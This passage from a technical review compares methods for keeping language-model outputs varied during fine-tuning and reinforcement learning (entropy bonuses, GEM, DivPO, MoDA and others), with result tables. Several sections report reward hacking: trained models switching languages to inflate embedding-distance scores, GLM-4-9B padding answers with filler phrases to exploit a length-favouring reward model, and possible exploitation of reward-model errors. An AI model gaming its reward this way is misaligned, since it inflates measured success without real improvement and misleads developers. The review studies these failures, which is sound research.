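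PAEC's majority-vote accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.6% over five tests, compared with 37.0% for the plain bonus and 35.5% for no bonus. Single-answer accuracy improved less, from 31.1% with the plain bonus to 32.7% with PAEC. Removing either the scores or the penalty lowered majority-vote accuracy by about three points. The scores identify places where the model is uncertain, but the team didn't test whether changing the words there would change the solution.

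### Varying the line of reasoning instead of the words

Info-GRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, tries to give the model several lines of reasoning while keeping it confident within each one. During training, half of the 16 answers to each problem come from the ordinary prompt. The other half come from the same prompt with a "random seed" added, which is simply a number from 1 to 10. The objective adds

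λ·(0.5·H − H_seed)

where H is the entropy of the answers to the ordinary prompt and H_seed is the entropy of the answers to the seeded one.

This is a modified form of mutual information (overall entropy minus the entropy that remains once the seed is known), which Kumar and colleagues had used in GANs. If each of ten seeds always led to a different solution, the mutual information would be log 10, or 2.30. If every seed led to the same random mixture of ten solutions, it would be zero, although the answers would be just as varied overall.

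Info-GRPO departs from true mutual information by measuring H on the ordinary prompt and giving it half weight. With full weight, training became unstable and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 52.5%, compared with 62.1% at half weight. With half weight, however, if the model ignored the seed, the two entropies would be about equal and the added term would be about −0.5λH, which penalizes entropy. Entropy fell faster with Info-GRPO than with GRPO, so some of the improvement may come from greater confidence rather than from more varied reasoning.

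Hu and colleagues found that adding seeds alone to ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%, while their full method, Info-GRPO, raised it to 49.1%. They acknowledge that they did not run a control with the same seed in every seeded prompt. On average across five mathematics tests, Info-GRPO beat GRPO by 2.9 to 4.0 points on three models but by only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. It beat Skywork-OR1, an earlier method that adjusts a bonus to keep entropy above a target, by 1.0 to 2.5 points on the three models where the team compared them.

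### Strong results with and without a bonus

The table compares single-answer accuracy with no bonus, a plain bonus and a modified bonus. For TRE, it shows the 99% version.

| Modified bonus | Model and test | None | Plain | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six mathematics tests | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, same tests | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
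| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics tests | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| TRE | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| TRE | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| TRE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| TRE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| AER | Qwen3-8B-Base, four mathematics tests | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
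| PAEC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics tests | 30.3% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Info-GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 53.2% | 62.1% |

The plain bonus beat no bonus in seven of the ten rows, but by less than a point in six of those seven. Every modified version beat the plain one, but in each row the researchers were testing their own method. The researchers gave no range over repeated training runs for any of these comparisons, and a few problems can make a large difference. In majority voting, SIREN beat the plain bonus by an average of 5.4 points over five tests, and about three fifths of that lead came from five AIME problems.

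Methods without an entropy bonus often scored almost as high as methods with one. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Clip-Cov, which leaves a few influential tokens out of each update, averaged 55.0% on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 55.4% for AER. Clip-Higher reached 51.3%, well above the tuned plain bonus. KL-Cov was within 0.1 points of TRE on MATH with the smaller model. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, CISPO, which changes only how clipping works, scored 32.3%, compared with 32.7% for PAEC.

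The rankings also change between studies. In the SIREN experiments, Clip-Cov scored 43.0% and the plain bonus 44.5%. AER beat the plain bonus by more than six points in its developers' test but by only 1.3 points when Yang and colleagues tried it on a smaller model. When Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy near its starting value, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than with GRPO.

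Zhang and colleagues themselves note that most recent training recipes omit the entropy bonus and that researchers still debate whether it is necessary. On this evidence it isn't, because other ways of slowing entropy loss can give similar accuracy. The case for modifying the bonus is stronger, because several teams have found gains over the plain version across several models, and the plain version risks ruining a training run.

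### Whether token entropy leads to different ideas

A model can have high token entropy and still repeat one idea in many wordings, like the model that always named the cat Luna. The main results of these six studies are mostly about accuracy, and their indirect measures of variety have limits. Jiang and colleagues found that SIREN's answers had higher perplexity (were less predictable) under the original model than those of other trained models, but sixteen copies of one unusual answer would also have high perplexity.

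Pass@k is more informative where answers can be checked. With 32 attempts per problem, AER's version of Qwen3-8B-Base solved 76.0% of the problems on average, compared with 66.0% for GRPO and 66.6% for the base model, so it found correct answers that the others missed. However, pass@k doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve a problem, because each solved problem counts only once.

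Hu and colleagues measured meaning more directly, by the distance between embeddings of whole lines of reasoning. Answers with different seeds were further apart than answers with the same seed, so the seeds did steer the model. But users never supply a seed, and this comparison doesn't show how varied the answers to an ordinary prompt are. Greater variety also didn't always improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, Info-GRPO produced the most varied reasoning of any method tested but solved 8.8% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for GRPO.

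Only two of the studies went beyond mathematical tasks, and neither measured variety of meaning there. Hu and colleagues tested programming, where Info-GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 37.6% to 40.9%. Huang and colleagues trained models on general requests and scored the answers with a reward model. For the smaller model, the average score was 3.88 with TRE and 3.19 with the plain bonus. The reward model's scores ranged only from −3.5 to 4.0, so an average this close to the top could partly reflect answers that exploit its errors, which the team did not investigate. With TRE, the most likely token had an average probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.88 under ordinary PPO. The wording was therefore less predictable, but the meaning may not have been more varied, since in Olmo 3's stories the meaning narrowed even as the wording became more varied.

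## Remedies that reward or preserve variety between whole answers, 2024 to 2026

Raising token entropy may only make a model phrase the same idea in more ways. Several methods since 2024 therefore aim for variety between whole answers. Some change how a model imitates examples during SFT, or which examples it imitates. Others change which answers count as preferred, or reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. These methods overlap with token-level ones. GEM, the earliest method here, adjusts token probabilities, but its developers judged it partly by the variety of whole answers.

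### Imitating examples less forcefully

In ordinary SFT, every training example raises the probability of its own next token by taking probability from the others. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third. One gradient step changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Further steps on this example keep shifting probability toward the third token until it has all of it, even if the others were also reasonable.

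Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, introduced GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) to weaken this pressure. GEM replaces the probabilities in the gradient with a sharpened version, q, proportional to p^(1/β). At their setting of β = 0.7, the changes become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the most likely wrong token is pushed down more than before and the rarest is pushed down less. The pressure also fades sooner. In a choice between two tokens, once the example's token reaches 90%, the push against the other is 0.04 instead of 0.10.

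If the training data is split 90–10 between two tokens, GEM's optimum is about 82–18. Li and colleagues proved that this optimum minimises reverse KL divergence from the data minus an entropy bonus. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) describes GEM more simply, finding that its gradient is the same as that of ordinary SFT applied to the model at temperature β. With perfect training, the result would match an ordinary SFT model sampled at a temperature of 1/β, or 1.43. Fine-tuning stops well before training is perfect, so the two can differ in practice. A fair test of GEM should still include the ordinary model at several temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues did for text GANs.

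Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers written by other language models. The model's entropy was 0.76 after training with GEM, compared with 0.42 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On HumanEval, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the programming problems at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the SFT model. Both models had a single-attempt accuracy of about 33%.

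Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated the comparison on newer models. The table shows their results for the base model OLMo-2-13B on short instructions. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases a model's answers share, so a lower score means more varied answers. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.0 | 4.3 |
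| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU, the paper's own method, combines GEM with extra weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. λ-PR is an earlier loss function also designed for diversity. GEM recovered more than half of the variety that SFT had removed, but slightly reduced quality.

GEM's effect on mathematics was mixed. On GSM8K, the share of problems that three models solved at least once was 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points lower after GEM than after ordinary SFT, although their average accuracy per attempt was higher. On the harder Minerva problems, all three models solved more with GEM. Models solved the most problems on every test with TOFU, but one model's average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Both results are hard to judge by variety alone, because a model can become less accurate on each attempt and still solve more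 problems over many attempts.

### Giving the model more varied examples

If SFT makes a model's answers less varied because the training examples lack variety, choosing more varied examples should help. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on story writing with *PRISM*, a method unrelated to the set of contested prompts with the same name. For each prompt, they collected answers from several teacher models, grouped them by meaning and picked a subset that covered as many groups as possible.

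They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens in the prompt, during both training and use. In training, the same prompt appears with different answers and different noise, so the model can learn to choose the kind of answer based on the noise. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 30 stories per prompt. Variety is the average embedding distance as a percentage, and judge models scored quality out of 100.

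| Training | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Noise only | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Varied examples only | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Both (PRISM) | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| GEM | 42.3 | 44.6 |

Choosing varied examples accounted for most of the gain in variety, which supports the view that the data matters at least as much as the training method. GEM achieved slightly more variety without either change, but PRISM's stories scored higher. Prompting the original model with verbalized sampling also gave a variety of 42.1, with a quality of 42.3. It is unclear why noise and varied examples each lowered quality slightly but together raised it by seven points.

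### Choosing the content before writing

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how it is written. SFT should improve the writing, but it also teaches the model to choose subjects that are common in its training examples. Their method trains the writing while leaving the choice of subject as it was after pretraining.

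1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. During SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the answer, and the answer. The training loss ignores nearly all the tags, so the model learns to write an answer that fits them but gets almost no training in which tags to choose.
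3. In use, the model first samples tags for the prompt, then writes an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

With x for the prompt, z for the tags and y for the answer, the intended distribution is

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x)·Q(y|x, z)

where R comes from pretraining and Q from SFT. If pretraining gives ten settings equal probability and SFT's examples use only one, ordinary SFT moves towards that one, while this method should keep all ten.

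Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes from scratch and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled every story on eight attributes, including genre, location and narrative structure, and the team averaged the entropy of the labels.

| Model size (weights) | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
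| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The method worked only when the model was pretrained on tagged data and chose tags before writing an answer. When the 1-billion-parameter model used tags only from SFT onwards, its entropy was 7.06, much closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. When the trained models wrote answers without choosing tags first, entropy was about the same as with ordinary SFT. The method barely lowered scores on standard tests, with the largest model averaging 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. To adopt it, however, developers would have to tag the pretraining data and train a new base model.

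The same team ran a controlled test of the data explanation, which the Olmo 3 study could not do. They fine-tuned the largest model on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model's own stories were more varied when the training stories were more varied. With tags, the variety of the model's stories depended much less on the training stories, and the variety of characters' personas hardly depended on them.

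### Preferring unusual good answers

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so developers can encourage variety by changing which pairs it trains on. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and change only how the pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples several answers to a prompt and scores them for quality. It uses the most unusual answer above a quality threshold as the preferred one and the least unusual of the poor answers as the rejected one.

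Suppose a user asks for a character's name and a short description. Three good answers are about Emma and one is about Ngozi, while the poor answers are mostly careless versions of Emma. Standard DPO might use the highest-scoring Emma answer as the preferred one. DivPO uses the Ngozi answer instead and pairs it with a typical careless Emma answer as the rejected one. It never pairs two good answers, so training doesn't directly penalise the good Emma answers. Like Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, DivPO is meant to make all good answers about equally likely, but it does this by choosing pairs rather than adjusting rewards.

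The result also depends on how unusualness is measured. According to *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues used the model's log-probability. That paper's own version of DivPO used entropy. An answer can have a low log-probability because it contains a new idea or because it expresses a familiar one in odd words.

### Separating entropy from the reference model

Another option is to change the loss instead of the pairs. The two parts of a KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the pull towards likely text, normally share a coefficient. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own coefficient:

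E[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)]

This is the usual KL penalty plus an entropy bonus weighted by α − β. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α). They also derived a version for preference pairs that, like DPO, needs no reward model.

The coefficient α then determines how strongly the policy favours the majority's preferred answer. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time at α = 0.1 and 99.9% at α = 0.2. At α = 1 the split is 80–20, matching people's preferences, but the reference model has much less influence. If two texts have equal rewards and the reference model considers one a million times less likely than the other, the policy makes it only about four times less likely at β = 0.1. An ordinary KL penalty with both coefficients at 1 would also give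 80–20, but would keep the reference model's odds between equally rewarded texts.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers, which can have a different effect from a temperature on each token. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 30%, another has 28%, and 42 others have 1% each. The best answer starts with the same word as the 42 others, while the 28% answer starts with a different word. A token temperature of 2 can then leave the best answer with 7% and the 28% answer with 38%. A temperature of 2 on whole answers keeps these two nearly equal and in the same order.

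Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model often repeated the same doctor's name and family relationship. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 added variety but produced strings of meaningless characters. Their method, with α twice β, gave similar variety with far fewer such errors. Quality still fell at high values of α, and the best settings lay between standard DPO and proportional representation. They suggest that some disagreement between annotators is noise, in which case favouring the majority can help.

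### Rewarding distance within a group

Reinforcement learning can measure variety directly because algorithms such as GRPO already sample several answers to each prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes DARLING, a 2025 method, as multiplying each answer's quality by a diversity score. An answer with zero quality therefore gets no reward, however diverse it is, whereas adding the two scores would reward it for diversity alone. The product can still favour a worse answer. An answer with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 gets 0.50, while one with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5 gets 0.45.

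*Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, presents a different method called MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment). The same model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first. Each answer earns a reward for quality, and a diversity reward if its quality is high enough:

d = min over the other answers of (1 − cosine similarity)/2

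An answer's diversity reward depends only on its distance from the closest of the other five. If five answers are identical and one is different, the five identical ones get no diversity reward. If the reward used the average distance instead, they would each get some because of the outlier.

The quality threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the original model writes five answers, and the threshold is the lowest of their scores plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore earn the diversity reward even if it scores below the original model's average.

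The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning. Embedding distance is averaged over four sets of open-ended requests, and accuracy over seven general tests.

| Training | Embedding distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| DARLING, its developers' choice of prompts | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, same prompts as MoDA | 0.312 | 57.9% |
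| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

MoDA's apparent gains in variety and quality, shown in the two columns, come from different uses of the model. The distances were measured on answers with role instructions, and the accuracies on single answers without them. More than four fifths of the accuracy gain came from two tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the original model did much better when allowed to reason first.

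Quality scores on the open-ended requests themselves are a better guide to whether added variety lowers quality. Without reasoning, MoDA raised quality from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers, but lowered it slightly on two sets of scientific tasks. With reasoning, average distance rose much further, from 0.174 to 0.695, but quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

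In variants of MoDA, adding the role instructions without training gave much less variety than the full method. Training on quality alone gave even less, while training on diversity alone gave the most variety but ruined accuracy when the model used its roles. When training used a weighted sum of quality and diversity with no threshold, the lowest of the three diversity weights tested brought only a modest gain in variety, and the two higher ones damaged accuracy when the model used its roles.

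MoDA ties its variety to the roles, so a user who wants a single answer can leave them out. But ordinary requests don't benefit, and if millions of users each ask once without a role, their answers could be as alike as before.

### The resemblance to GAN discriminators

A reward model that scores one answer at a time gives six identical answers the same reward, so it doesn't encourage variety. Salimans and colleagues saw the same weakness in GAN discriminators that rate one image at a time. Minibatch discrimination and packing (PacGAN) let a discriminator detect repetition by evaluating several images together. Similarly, a reward can account for repetition if it includes a measure of the distance between answers in a group.

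This similarity in form does not establish that one method came from the other. *Forty Shades of Blue* credits multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners develop different behaviours. Li and colleagues note that GEM's equations have the structure of a GAN but say GEM's purpose is entirely different.

A discriminator that sees groups of real images can learn how much they vary, and can penalise a generator for too much variety as well as too little. A fixed distance, by contrast, has no such reference, so a reward based on it always favours more variety. The closest GAN equivalent is the pulling-away term, which also follows a fixed formula. For language models, groups of human answers to the same prompt could provide the reference, much as Skobelev and colleagues used human survey answers to identify models that were too varied.

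### Raising the score without adding ideas

A model trained to raise a diversity score can do so in ways that readers wouldn't value. Self-BLEU compares words and phrases, so replacing words with synonyms improves the score, and random words would improve it even more. Judged by Self-BLEU alone, λ-PR would be the best choice in Klypa and Cherednichenko's table. It looks four times as varied as the base model by this measure, but its answers were much worse.

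Embedding distance is harder to exploit, but features other than ideas can still affect it. During MoDA's development, models learned to switch languages, because an embedding model can place a translation far from the original. The team added penalties for using the wrong language, excessive length and mentioning the role number. These penalties stop only the tricks developers have noticed. GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with unnecessary phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model gave longer text higher scores. Removing the phrases raised its NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training.

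Researchers can check for gains in variety with a measure that differs from the training reward. Alongside embedding distance, the MoDA team used a classifier trained to predict whether one answer entails another. Without reasoning, average embedding distance rose by 155%, while the classifier's score rose by only 13%, from 0.427 to 0.482. The scales differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the classifier gives much weaker evidence that the answers had become different in content.

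An example from *Forty Shades of Blue* shows that a pattern can persist even when the score changes a lot. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. With MoDA, the six roles produced six different books, which is an improvement, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The variety apparently came partly from completing similar titles in different ways.

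### Story arcs and openings

The main objection to these methods is that researchers have measured their success too superficially. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined two features of stories, the type of opening and the emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall through the plot). Both still collapsed after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data reflects unstated tastes for certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies.

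This is plausible because most of the scores above would barely reflect such a pattern. A story about a fisherman in Norway and one about a pilot in Peru can have distant embeddings and share few words, yet both may begin with the weather and end in reconciliation. Contradiction scores have a similar weakness, because stories with different characters and events can contradict each other without differing in structure. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final Olmo 3 models' stories still contradicted one another more than they agreed, with scores of 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together.

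Springer and colleagues' results partly address this concern, since narrative structure was one of the eight attributes their judge model labelled. But their average could still hide a collapse in structure if names and locations became more varied. They also trained only with SFT, so they didn't test whether the variety would survive preference training, which the workshop paper identifies as the cause. Adding arcs and openings to the diversity reward would address those two patterns, but a model could then become repetitive in some other feature that the reward doesn't cover.
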